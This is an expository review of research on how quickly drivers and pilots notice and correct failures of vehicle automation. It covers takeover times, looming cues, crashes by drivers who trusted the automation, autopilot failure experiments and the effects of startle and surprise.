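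Some of these people may have reacted to the blocking car but later forgotten it or remembered it as too far away. Others may have followed a habit, such as overtaking on the left, and been right by luck. A driver who notices that the right lane is empty can also choose correctly without noticing what is on the left. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that awareness doesn't matter, but it does suggest that drivers can sometimes make the right choice even if they can't describe the traffic afterwards.

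The driver with the book has a predicted takeover time of 3.25 seconds. If she looks up half a second after the chime, she will have less than three seconds to see the road before she first brakes or steers. By then she could know which lanes the other cars are in if she has checked her mirrors, but she probably won't know exactly where they are.

The driver also can't wait until she understands the traffic around her. With a seven-second budget, full braking has to start within 5.3 seconds, which leaves her less than five seconds to look. People in the first clip experiment needed seven to twelve seconds to rebuild the whole scene. She may have enough time if she only needs to find out whether the lane beside her is free, but none of these experiments measured how long that takes someone who has just put down a book.

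### How far to trust the clips

The clip experiments probably overstate how quickly ordinary drivers would understand the traffic around them. The participants weren't absorbed in anything else when a clip began, and they knew they would have to rebuild the traffic. Most were young men, and participants in both experiments were recruited from an engineering university, where people tend to have better spatial skills than the general population. In the later experiment, the researchers excluded eight of the 40 participants, one of them for performing poorly.

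Students are common participants in takeover experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' pooled data, nearly half of the experiments that reported participants' ages had an average age of 30 or below. Many students seldom drive, and people who drove more often tended to rebuild the traffic scenes better. Older drivers might do better because of their experience or worse because of their age, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

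Forgetting biases the results in the opposite direction. Gugerty found that people forget where cars were while reporting their positions, so participants may have known more when the clip stopped than they put on the map. The small monitor also gave them a narrower view than a windscreen, and the researchers removed any engine noise that might have helped them notice a nearby car.

Watching traffic passively instead of driving could make people better or worse at understanding it. Lu and colleagues cite Gugerty's finding that people remember hazardous cars better when they are driving, but also an experiment by Mackenzie and Harris in which people were slower to detect hazards when driving than when watching a video. On balance, they think their results may underestimate the time drivers need. The order in which people learn about the traffic around them, from the lanes to the number of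 cars to their positions, is probably more reliable than the exact number of seconds.

### Steering after the takeover

Drivers may need even longer before they steer normally. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in another. After each switch-off, the driver had to drive manually for at least a minute.

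Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, then many more, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. The car's movement within its lane followed a similar pattern, increasing sharply after 10 to 15 seconds. A car that holds its line for the first ten seconds may therefore look well controlled when the driver is hardly steering. Drivers did better when the automation switched off on schedule, probably because they could predict it and were more often already watching the road.

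Merat and colleagues suggest that 40 seconds might count as a "comfortable transition time". That is a reasonable target for a planned handover, such as before a motorway exit, but drivers may be able to avoid a crash sooner. The experiment measured steering and gaze, not what drivers understood, and the takeovers it timed were not emergencies. The sample size is also slightly unclear, because the paper reports results for 37 drivers, but 46 took part and 12 had missing data, which would leave 34.

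### Whether drivers use the time they have

These times all assume that drivers spend them looking at the traffic. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Researchers tested 97 people in two simulators. While the car drove itself, participants were given activities such as watching a film, playing Tetris, reading a magazine and solving puzzles. After two to four minutes, a beep and a visual alert signalled them to take over, and they had up to 30 seconds to do so.

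Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the takeover request. They looked mainly at the road and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's display for an explanation. People using a phone often kept using it as they started to drive, so they took over quickly but had little chance to understand what was happening. Others took more than ten seconds, some because they were carefully putting things away.

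The mirror result may be less worrying than it sounds. Drivers had to slow down for roadworks or speed up as congestion cleared, so they had less reason to check behind them than someone about to change lanes. The instruction to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe also let them decide what "ready" meant. Still, people who watch clips for a memory test have a reason to look in every mirror, and many drivers seem not to do so unprompted.

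Drivers may need less time if they already know something about the traffic when they are asked to take over. Lu, Happee and de Winter describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a strip of lights told drivers about possible hazards while the automation was on. These drivers watched the road more, and on taking over were more likely to steer and less likely to slam on the brakes. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers' readiness under different hazards and mental loads, cites evidence that alerts adapted to the driver's state also improve takeovers.

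Knowing more about the traffic may not make takeover much faster. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with better awareness were faster at immediate responses, such as looking back at the road. But awareness did little more to explain takeover time once the model accounted for another factor.

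## Failures that come without a warning

If the automation gives no takeover request, the driver has to work out that the car won't deal with the problem. She may not be able to see the danger when it begins, and even once she sees it, she may not realise that she has to act. Both delays use up her time budget. Some drivers never respond to a silent failure, and the average delay of about 0.6 seconds without a request doesn't include them.

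### When a stationary car looks stationary

A driver can easily see a car in her lane from 200 metres away, but not that it has stopped. The car's image grows as she approaches, which researchers call *looming*, and the rate of growth is an important clue to how soon she will reach it.

The image of a car of width *W* at distance *D* is about *W*/*D* radians wide. If the distance shrinks at speed *v*, the image grows at about *Wv*/*D*² radians per second, so halving the distance makes it grow four times as fast. The table uses a car 1.8 metres wide and the motorway speed of 27.8 metres per second.

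| Time until collision | Distance | Growth of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 278 m | 0.0006 rad/s |
| 7 s | 194 m | 0.0013 rad/s |
| 4.6 s | 129 m | 0.0030 rad/s |
| 2 s | 56 m | 0.016 rad/s |

Suppose a driver notices the growth once it reaches 0.003 radians (about a sixth of a degree) per second. This happens at a distance of √(*Wv*/0.003), or 129 metres. Even if she has been watching the road, she then has 4.6 seconds before the collision. Allowing for braking, she has 2.9 seconds to decide and reach the pedal, compared with 5.3 seconds if a chime sounds seven seconds before the collision.

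The threshold is an assumption, and drivers will differ. But the distance depends on the square root of the threshold, so a large error in the threshold causes a smaller error in the distance. A driver who needs twice as much growth notices at 91 metres, with 3.3 seconds left, and one who needs half as much notices at 183 metres, with 6.6 seconds left.

Crashes and near-crashes in ordinary driving suggest a similar distance. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) uses *inverse time to collision*, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, and cites research in which most drivers reacted within a second of this measure reaching about 0.2 per second. In the motorway scene, it reaches that value five seconds before the collision, 139 metres from the stationary car.

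Other cues can alert the driver sooner. Hazard lights, or cars ahead moving out of the lane, may show from several hundred metres away that something is wrong. The driver might also notice that the car ahead stays level with a bridge or a road sign. A wider vehicle looms earlier, so with the same threshold she would notice a lorry 2.5 metres wide at 152 metres. But traffic can hide the obstacle until very late, and none of these cues helps a driver who is reading. If she first looks up three seconds before the collision, she has 1.3 seconds to start braking fully.

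### Crashing with eyes on the road

Victor and colleagues (2018) showed that drivers can watch an obstacle approach and still hit it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes two of their experiments, with 76 drivers in all, and analyses the videos in more detail.

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Wizard of Oz car, a Volvo driven by someone in the back seat. It followed another car around a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told participants, in writing or in a classroom session, to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, such as when there was an object in the lane. Participants who looked away too often or for too long received reminders.

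After 30 minutes, the participants' car approached a rubbish bag or an inflatable car lying in the lane. Participants could first see the object from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front hid it again with about eight seconds left, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it with about three seconds left. The participants' car neither braked nor warned them.

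Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object, even though all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 braked, about half never began to steer, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take their hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 (27%) |
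| Rubbish bag in the lane | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no detectable difference to when they started steering in the second experiment. Among its 60 drivers, those who had to hold the wheel typically started steering 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, and the others 1.58 seconds before, a difference well within chance. The requirement seems an obvious remedy, especially since American investigators had found long periods of hands-off driving before several real crashes. But holding the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, which is little help to a driver who doesn't yet think she needs to steer.

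Drivers noticed the larger object sooner. They typically first showed surprise 8.5 seconds before reaching the inflatable car and 6.5 seconds before reaching the bag. But they did not steer significantly earlier for the car, so most of the two extra seconds went unused.

Some of these drivers may have thought that hitting a bag or a balloon would do no harm. There was no other traffic, and everyone knew they were in an experiment with staff in the car. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road. The experiments do show that drivers can look at an obstacle with their hands on the wheel and still hit it.

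### Where drivers looked before they crashed

Drivers in *Were they in the loop during automated driving?* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2017) received a warning, but it was ambiguous. Seventy-five people supervised a simulated Level 2 car at 113 km/h. For 100 seconds before each event, the researchers gave some drivers a clear view and showed others light fog or fog that hid the road completely. One group answered quiz questions behind the heavy fog, and another did a memory task with a clear view.

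When the fog lifted or the task ended, a flashing yellow symbol showed that the automation was "uncertain", and drivers had to judge for themselves whether to take over. In two of the six events, the vehicle in front braked hard three seconds later. A driver who did nothing would hit it after about three more seconds.

Nineteen of the 75 drivers crashed in the first of these events and four in the second. Drivers who could see the road beforehand were not clearly safer. Five of the 15 with a clear view and no other task crashed the first time, compared with two of the 15 who had been doing a quiz while heavy fog obscured the road. With such small groups, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

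The drivers who crashed looked at the road differently from the others. In the first two seconds after the alert, the drivers who crashed made 51% of their fixations on the centre of the road, where the hazard would appear. The others made 70.5% of their fixations there in the first second and 84% in the second. In the third second, the drivers who crashed looked at the centre more than the others did, 97% of the time compared with 71%. Louw and colleagues suggest that the drivers who crashed were either taken by surprise or trusted the car to handle the hazard.

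The researchers recommend directing drivers' attention to a hazard at least six seconds before a crash. That looks like a bare minimum, because the alert in their experiment came about six seconds before impact and a quarter of the drivers still crashed the first time.

*Coming Back into the Loop* uses the same experiment to distinguish between when drivers switched off the automation and when they began to avoid the crash. Drivers with a clear view and no other task switched it off after 3.70 seconds on average, compared with 4.53 seconds for those whose view had been obscured by heavy fog. Yet every group began its evasive manoeuvre at about the same time, between 4.7 and 5.1 seconds after the alert.

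Starting to evade late predicted a crash, but taking over slowly did not. In the cases that Louw and colleagues could analyse, every driver who crashed had started to evade after the inverse time to collision passed about 0.3 per second. Some others started just as late but avoided a crash by steering, while those who crashed had only braked. In the motorway scene, the measure reaches 0.3 when the stationary car is 93 metres away, 3.3 seconds before the collision. Full braking at that point would still prevent the collision because the car is already stationary, whereas the vehicle in the simulator was still slowing down.

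### When the car steers out of its lane

Drivers cope better with some silent failures than with others. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues simulated steering errors on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. The researchers work for BMW, and an independent institute ran the test drives. Twenty people drove hands-free at about 105–113 km/h while a safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, first with an urgent warning and then without any warning.

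The 18 drivers with usable videos responded 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the car began to drift, and were significantly faster with the warning. The drift without a warning always came second, so practice should have made drivers faster at it. The warning may therefore help more than the comparison shows.

All the drivers managed both drifts, although several crossed the lane marking with one wheel and the safety driver sometimes helped steady the car afterwards. But the researchers triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and traffic was light, so the result is weak evidence of how a driver who is reading would respond.

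In SAFER's *Where do drivers look*, a pilot study with 14 drivers, the car silently left its lane on a test track. Drivers either corrected it at once or trusted it and let it drift. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel may help more in this type of failure, because a driver holding the wheel can resist a sudden turn by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road had to put their hands back on the wheel. This led to more successful responses when the car drifted.

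The failure in the motorway scene is less visible than a car leaving its lane, because the car keeps driving smoothly in its lane, as it has all morning. The driver has to notice that it has not slowed down.

### Waiting for the car to act

On the Swedish track, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues explain this with *predictive processing*, a theory of the brain that *Great expectations*, by Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, applies to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will pick up next. When a prediction is wrong, the person either revises it or acts to remove the mismatch.

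A driver who does her own braking does not expect the image of a car ahead to keep growing quickly, so she brakes when it does. If she expects the automation to brake, she expects the image to grow for a while and then stop, so she tolerates more growth before anything seems wrong.

This can take up most of her time. In the motorway scene, a car that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 77 metres to stop. A driver who is used to this braking sees nothing unusual until she is 77 metres from the stationary car. If her car then fails to slow down, she has one second to start braking fully.

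A simpler explanation is that automation slows every part of a driver's response. After half an hour with little to do, she may be drowsy or out of practice. If so, she should notice the obstacle late as well as respond late, whereas a driver who is waiting for the car to act should notice it at the usual time and then hesitate.

The Swedish videos are more consistent with hesitation. The table shows when drivers took each step, as a median time before reaching the object. The figures for hands on the wheel exclude drivers whose hands were already on it.

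| Step | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.34 s | 7.57 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 2.40 s | 1.23 s |
| Start of steering | 1.91 s | 1.10 s |

Drivers with high trust noticed something unusual at least as early as the others, but began to steer 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in that time.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study with pedestrians as hazards, had similar results. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later in Level 2 than in manual driving, and were closer to a collision when they did. They were not consistently slower to look at the pedestrian. The only significant difference in looking times was for a pedestrian who never stepped into the road, and the paper reports it as a possible chance result.

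Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of expectation. They compared drivers using adaptive cruise control with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. When the vehicle in front braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the drivers with ordinary cruise control. Neither group had been using the pedals to control speed, so foot position is unlikely to explain the delay. But the adaptive system's users may also have been watching the vehicle in front less closely.

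If drivers were slow simply because they had less to do, automating the steering as well should slow them further. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) cites one simulator study in which automating the steering worsened responses and two that found little or no effect.

Expectation doesn't fully explain the crashes, however. Twenty-five of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object. They tended to show surprise earlier than the 21 who crashed, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten and colleagues examined the drive before the object appeared and linked crashing to looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre and responding slowly to reminders. Looking too little was the most common of these signs, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Trust may have made drivers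 hesitate, and those who had been paying poor attention may then have hesitated too long.

The evidence on trust also has a weakness, because the researchers asked drivers about it after the event. A driver who has just hit an inflatable car has a reason to say she thought her own car would stop. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of a cause. Hindsight can't so easily explain why high-trust drivers noticed the object on time but steered late, since that finding comes from the videos. However, the researchers still grouped the drivers by the trust ratings they gave afterward.

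### Drivers who were told in time

Drivers who are waiting for the car to act should do much better if they know that the automation is off. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested this in *Automation Aftereffects*, on the same type of test track but with automation that drivers did not have to supervise. Seventeen people received a takeover request shortly before roadworks came into view, after either 4 or 14 minutes of automated driving. All took over and none collided. They drove through the roadworks much as they did after manual driving.

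Like Victor and colleagues' experiment, a later one had a car swerve to reveal a stationary object. Takeover requests came 9 or 18 seconds before the potential collision (Pipkorn, 2021). *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed.

By the time the object appeared, these drivers were in charge of the car and had no automation to wait for, which fits the expectation account. But the request also gave them more time to prepare and drew their attention back to driving, so the experiments can't show how much each factor helped. An early request also doesn't solve silent failures, because a system can't warn the driver about an obstacle it hasn't detected.

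Some drivers wait because waiting has worked before. In *Do you trust me?*, the car swerved by itself when a hazard suddenly appeared. Most participants let it, after only a couple of hours with the system on public roads. The study infers trust from their inaction and did not ask them about it, so some may have had no time to respond. They behaved much like the Swedish drivers who crashed, but their inaction was harmless because the car swerved.

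The Swedish drivers had less excuse for expecting this, since the researchers had told them that the car might not respond to objects in the lane. But they had also spent half an hour in a car that they barely had to control. Under the knowledge condition for blame, such a driver may know about the obstacle and what a collision would do, and be mistaken only about whether she has to prevent it.

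## How quickly pilots recognise and correct automation failures

Pilots also misjudge what their automation will do. Chen (2025), in *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, cites a survey of 200 airline pilots who reported an average of three automation surprises a year. Of the 180 cases recorded, 90% did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and 1% led to damage. Pilots discovered most of the problems themselves, but often only after the flight had been affected.

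### Obvious and subtle failures

*Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) describes two simulator experiments, run for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on how long pilots take to recognise and correct automation failures. Twenty-nine pilots took part in the first and 24 in the second, some in both. Each flew alone in a simulated Piper Malibu, a small propeller aircraft. All were qualified to fly on instruments and had used autopilots before. The researchers told them that the study was about routine autopilot use, then made something fail about every 15 minutes.

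The failures ranged from a violent roll to the nose drifting by a fifth of a degree per second. The table gives both the median and the mean.

| Failure | What the researchers timed | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls at 12–15° per second | First response | 3.1 s | 3.2 s |
| Trim runs away, nose down | First action | 6.1 s | 12.2 s |
| Trim runs away, nose up | First action | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |
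| Aircraft rolls at 6° per second | Switching off the autopilot | 8.5 s | 16.5 s |
| Nose drifts down at 0.2° per second | First response | 12.5 s | 16.6 s |
| Attitude indicator drifts | Recognising the general problem | 34.8 s | 48.8 s |

The means are mostly well above the medians because a few pilots took a very long time. With the 6° roll, the fastest pilot switched off the autopilot after 1.8 seconds and the slowest after 107. When the nose drifted slowly in the first experiment, three pilots never diagnosed the failure and flew the aircraft by hand with the autopilot still on.

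The attitude indicator shows whether the wings are level. In the second experiment it drifted until it showed a right bank in level flight, so the autopilot, which relied on it, banked the aircraft left. Pilots first got the wings level again after 22 seconds on average, but took 49 seconds to recognise the type of problem and 59 to identify the faulty instrument. They could do this partly because they could see a faint horizon between the cloud layers.

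A slow failure can lead to a steeper bank than a sudden one. The faulty indicator led to an average maximum bank of 48 degrees, compared with 38 degrees for the violent roll, because pilots let the failure continue for longer.

Some pilots deliberately delayed switching off the autopilot. Eighteen responded to the 6° roll by switching it off first, after 5.9 seconds on average. Ten overpowered it by hand or steered through it first, and took 26.3 seconds to switch it off. According to Beringer and Harris, a pilot might do this because their organisation prefers them to work with the autopilot if a fault seems mild, or because they own the aircraft and want to observe the fault so that the mechanic can find it more cheaply.

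Training didn't prevent slow responses. Pilots who flew through one of the milder failures reported nearly twice as many recent hours of instruction and simulated instrument flying as those who switched off the autopilot at once. Over half of them flew for a living. Their response times, like those of drivers given a long warning, partly reflect how they chose to use the time. However, pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster.

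### Thirteen pilots who did not recover

Runaway trim was the most dangerous failure. Trim holds the nose at a chosen angle so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. If the trim motor runs away, it keeps pushing the nose up or down. At first the autopilot compensates, which hides the problem while it grows. Switching off the autopilot doesn't stop the motor, so the pilot has to hold down a button to interrupt it, then find and pull the right circuit breaker.

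In the nose-down version, pilots took a median of 16.1 seconds to pull the breaker, ten seconds longer than they took to make their first action. The slowest took 160 seconds. Thirteen of the 24 pilots didn't recover. The simulator froze when they were still descending fast within 30 metres of the ground or had exceeded the aircraft's speed limit.

Beringer and Harris describe one of these flights, in which the trim ran away while the aircraft was climbing with its nose 2.6 degrees up. The nose was 2.8 degrees below the horizon after 1.6 seconds and 18.3 degrees below after 6.7 seconds, and it reached 30.3 degrees below just before the simulator froze. In a dive like that, the aircraft is already more than 15 degrees nose-down when a pilot who takes the median 6.1 seconds first acts.

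A warning tone made no visible difference to recovery. It sounded for half of the pilots when the trim ran away, and seven of them failed to recover, compared with six in the group without a tone. The groups were small, and every pilot had a warning light, so the comparison can't show how pilots would have done with no warning. Some may not have heard the tone, which was high-pitched. Two pilots in the first experiment never noticed it, possibly because of hearing loss. Pilots who hear an alarm also have to know which breaker to pull, and these pilots' last autopilot training had been a median of three years earlier.

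The failure rate of 13 in 24 is a worst case because the real autopilot that the simulation was based on switches itself off when the trim runs away. The simulated one stayed on, as some other models do. The simulator also didn't move, so pilots couldn't feel the aircraft's motion. That probably matters more for a sudden roll than for a slow build-up of trim.

The accidents that prompted the research still suggest that the danger is real. One pilot told air traffic control that he couldn't turn off his autopilot and was struggling with the aircraft. He crashed 45 minutes later on the approach to Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Investigators found the trim fully nose-down, which meant he would have had to pull with about 45 pounds (200 newtons) of force just to fly level. He had plenty of time, but he seems to have misdiagnosed the fault.

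### How long regulators assumed a pilot would take

A regulator that approves an autopilot has to assume how quickly the pilot will respond, because almost any failure is harmless if the pilot corrects it soon enough. Beringer and Harris describe the American rules for small aircraft as they stood in 1997. The rules required that, if the autopilot drove a control surface to its limit, the aircraft would not bank by more than 60 degrees or put excessive loads on its frame within a "reasonable period of time".

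FAA guidance interpreted this as three seconds after the pilot detected the failure. Test practice allowed another second for detecting an obvious failure, making four seconds. If the autopilot was guiding the aircraft down to a runway, the delay after detection was only one second, on the theory that pilots watch their instruments more closely then.

There was little evidence for the three-second and one-second delays. In a 1983 article on autopilot litigation, Cooling and Herbers wrote that no studies supported either figure. FAA staff later suggested that the figures came from tests of airline pilots at an air force base in the 1960s. Beringer and Harris found no significant difference in response time between pilots whose trim ran away on approach and those whose trim ran away in a climb, so their results did not support the shorter delay.

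In the most violent failure, a four-second allowance was realistic only for the typical pilot. The median time to switch off the autopilot was 3.1 seconds, but about a fifth of the pilots took five seconds or more, and one took 43. In the 6° roll, even the pilots who switched it off at once averaged 5.9 seconds. The researchers calculated that the allowance would need to be nine seconds to cover 90% of pilots in that case.

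Whether a pilot responds fast enough depends on how quickly the situation becomes dangerous. The table shows how far the aircraft would bank if the pilot did nothing until a given moment.

| Pilot first acts after | Bank at 5° per second | Bank at 15° per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 15° | 45° |
| 4 s | 20° | 60° |
| 6 s | 30° | 90° |

A pilot who needs six seconds to respond would seem competent in the slower roll, but in the faster one the aircraft would bank to about 90 degrees. Most pilots in the experiment, however, turned the controls against the faster roll before or while switching off the autopilot, and so stayed below 60 degrees. Their reflexes partly made up for a delay that the four-second rule didn't cover.

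### Startle and surprise

People often explain a pilot's slow response by saying that the pilot was startled, using the word for both startle and surprise. *Startle* is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang, in which the eyes blink, the muscles tense and the heart speeds up. *Surprise* is the effect of a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened. Either can occur without the other, as when a person jumps at a balloon they knew would burst or is surprised by something silent and gradual.

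*Startle Effect Management*, a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), points out that people can be surprised when something expected does not happen. A car that fails to brake when its driver expects it to is one example. NLR considers surprise without startle the most common case on the flight deck, and found no evidence in accident data that startling events end worse. EASA has not adopted the study's views.

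Startle alone seems to delay a simple response very little. In *Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1983), 30 students watched a simulated air traffic control screen. After an hour the radar failed, and a noise behind them signalled that they should turn in their chairs and start pressing keys to match numbers on a display. The noise was as quiet as in practice for half of the students and a 104-decibel burst for the rest.

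The startled students made their first response after 2.91 seconds on average, nearly the same as the 2.84 seconds for those who heard a quiet noise. But the startled group's times varied more, because some appeared dazed and others started almost immediately, whereas the students who heard the quiet noise all turned calmly and began. The startled students also pressed more wrong keys in the first minute, 3.1 on average compared with 1.9.

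In a review of this and similar experiments, Thackray (1988), in *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, estimated how long different abilities take to recover:

- People can usually make a simple, deliberate response within one to three seconds.
- Continuous control, such as keeping a pointer on a target, is worst in the same one to three seconds and can be slightly impaired for up to ten.
- Processing information can be impaired for 17 to 60 seconds.

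Startle's lasting effect on reasoning matters most when judging a pilot or driver. Someone may have their hands on the controls within three seconds and still be reasoning poorly half a minute later, long after most road emergencies are over. Startle also tended to affect people more if they were slower or less skilled at a task beforehand.

These are laboratory results, mostly from people who knew what to do when they heard the noise. The students in the radar experiment even knew that an emergency was coming and that the noise might be loud. A field study that Thackray cites is more encouraging. Ziperman and Smith set off airbags without warning in the cars of 51 drivers. The drivers turned the steering wheel by 72 degrees on average, which turned the tyres only about three or four degrees, and they kept control of their cars.

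Airline pilots may do worse when startled at a critical moment. Martin, Murray and Bates's *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events* describes an experiment in which 18 pilots qualified on the aircraft type flew two approaches in cloud too low to allow a landing. On the first, the researchers startled them 12 metres above the height at which they had to decide whether to land. An airliner descending at a typical 3.7 metres per second covers that distance in just over three seconds.

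*A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (Martin, Murray and colleagues, 2016) reports considerable cognitive impairment in about a third of participants in a Boeing 737 simulator. If these were the same 18 pilots, about six were impaired. The startling approach always came first, so practice could explain part of any difference between the two approaches. Still, an impairment that affects one pilot in three would be easy to miss in an average.

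### A stall that pilots had just practised

Surprise has a larger effect when the right response is complicated. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through a stall twice, once with warning and once without. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot has to push the nose down, which can feel wrong when the aircraft is already falling.

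The pilots, who averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours, had a briefing on the recovery procedure and then practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. In the forewarned test, the researchers told them that a stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the surprise test, the researchers said that the next part of the session was about illusions of movement. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which made him look away from the instruments.

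Forewarned pilots responded after 2.02 seconds on average, and surprised pilots after 4.12 seconds. The surprised pilots also recovered less well, which the researchers judged by checking four parts of the procedure.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when forewarned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
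| Pushed far enough and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots followed fewer parts of the procedure when surprised than when they knew what was coming, and none followed more. All 20 still recovered safely both times, and the researchers considered their overall performance adequate. The criteria were strict, and many pilots missed some even without the surprise.

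The pilots probably spent some of the extra two seconds looking back at the instruments. Landman and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the response time as a measure of skill. The distraction explains the poorer procedure less well, because the pilots were looking at the same displays in both tests by the time they were pushing on the controls.

The researchers think that surprised pilots had to *reframe*, or replace their understanding of what was happening, before they could recall the right procedure. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". A forewarned pilot does this before the stall begins. The pilots reported no significant increase in anxiety when surprised, so a real stall, in which they would be afraid, might be harder still.

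Earlier experiments suggested that surprise slows responses less than it did in the stall experiment. According to Thackray, unexpected events lengthened response times by 22 to 35% at most. In one of these studies, secretaries had to press a button near their typewriters when a buzzer sounded, once or twice a week for months. In the first month they took 0.8 seconds, a third longer than when they were expecting the buzzer. But the secretaries already knew what the buzzer meant. In the stall experiment the response time doubled, and even if half of the increase was due to looking away, surprise would still have lengthened it by about 50%.

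The surprised pilots also lost more height, 516 metres on average compared with 460. If the stall had begun 490 metres above the ground, the average forewarned pilot would have levelled off with 30 metres to spare and the average surprised pilot would have crashed. Individual pilots differed by more than the two averages did, and the distraction also affected the height loss. Still, a modest delay that is harmless at one height can be fatal at a lower one, even if the pilot does exactly the same thing.

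### How much attention is left over

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment designed to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator. Six contained an event, such as an engine failure or a lightning strike, and two were a normal take-off and landing. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even. Afterwards they rated how startled and how surprised they had been from 1 to 5.

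The table compares five of the scenarios. The last two columns show how much slower and less accurate the pilots were at the number task than when they did it on the runway.

| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Extra response time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s | −30 points |
| False stall alarm | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s | −10 points |
| Main display goes black | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s | −2 points |
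| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s | −5 points |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s | −2 points |

After Chen and colleagues allowed for differences between scenarios and between pilots, each extra point of startle was associated with a delay of 0.049 seconds. Surprise had no significant effect. This experiment and the stall experiment measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The number task measures how much attention a pilot has left over, not how long the pilot took to recognise the failure or whether they chose the right response. The researchers also suspect that their events were too easy to understand for surprise to have much effect.

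Startle had a small effect, about 0.2 seconds from one end of the scale to the other. Having to recover the aircraft mattered more. Lightning was the most startling event, but the pilot didn't have to respond to it, and the delay was no longer than in a normal take-off. The engine failure, which made the aircraft roll and turn, took up far more of the pilots' attention.

More experienced pilots slowed down less, with a correlation of −0.60 between flying hours and delay. They were also older, so the effects of experience and age are hard to separate. However, NLR cites an experiment by Kochan in which greater expertise didn't significantly improve how pilots handled unexpected events, but good general judgement did.

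### What carries over to drivers

The three seconds that trained pilots need to respond to a violent roll aren't necessarily a minimum for drivers. A pilot with a faulty attitude indicator has to work out which of several systems is wrong, while a driver approaching a stationary car can see the problem and usually has only two remedies, the brake and the steering wheel. The twelve seconds pilots took to notice a slow drift of the nose are therefore a poor guide to how long a driver takes to notice a car.

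The difference between acting and understanding probably applies to both pilots and drivers, as does the effect of expectation. Expectation delayed pilots in a stall much as it delayed drivers who were waiting for their car to brake. Both groups could perform the manoeuvre but did not at first realise that the situation called for it.

Selection should make pilots steadier than drivers. Airlines commonly test applicants for resistance to stress, and NLR thinks it unlikely that people who startle extremely easily would become pilots. Nobody screens drivers this way, so the worst reactions on the road may well be worse than any in these experiments. Even among pilots, though, NLR notes that reactions to a startling event varied considerably in an experiment by Martin and colleagues.

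Drilled procedures give pilots something to do before they understand the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which some crews learned, through a briefing and an hour of simulator practice, to bring the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80% and level the wings before analysing the problem and deciding what to do. Gillen, who presented the results, told the foundation that such training can help crews through the period when startle impairs their thinking.

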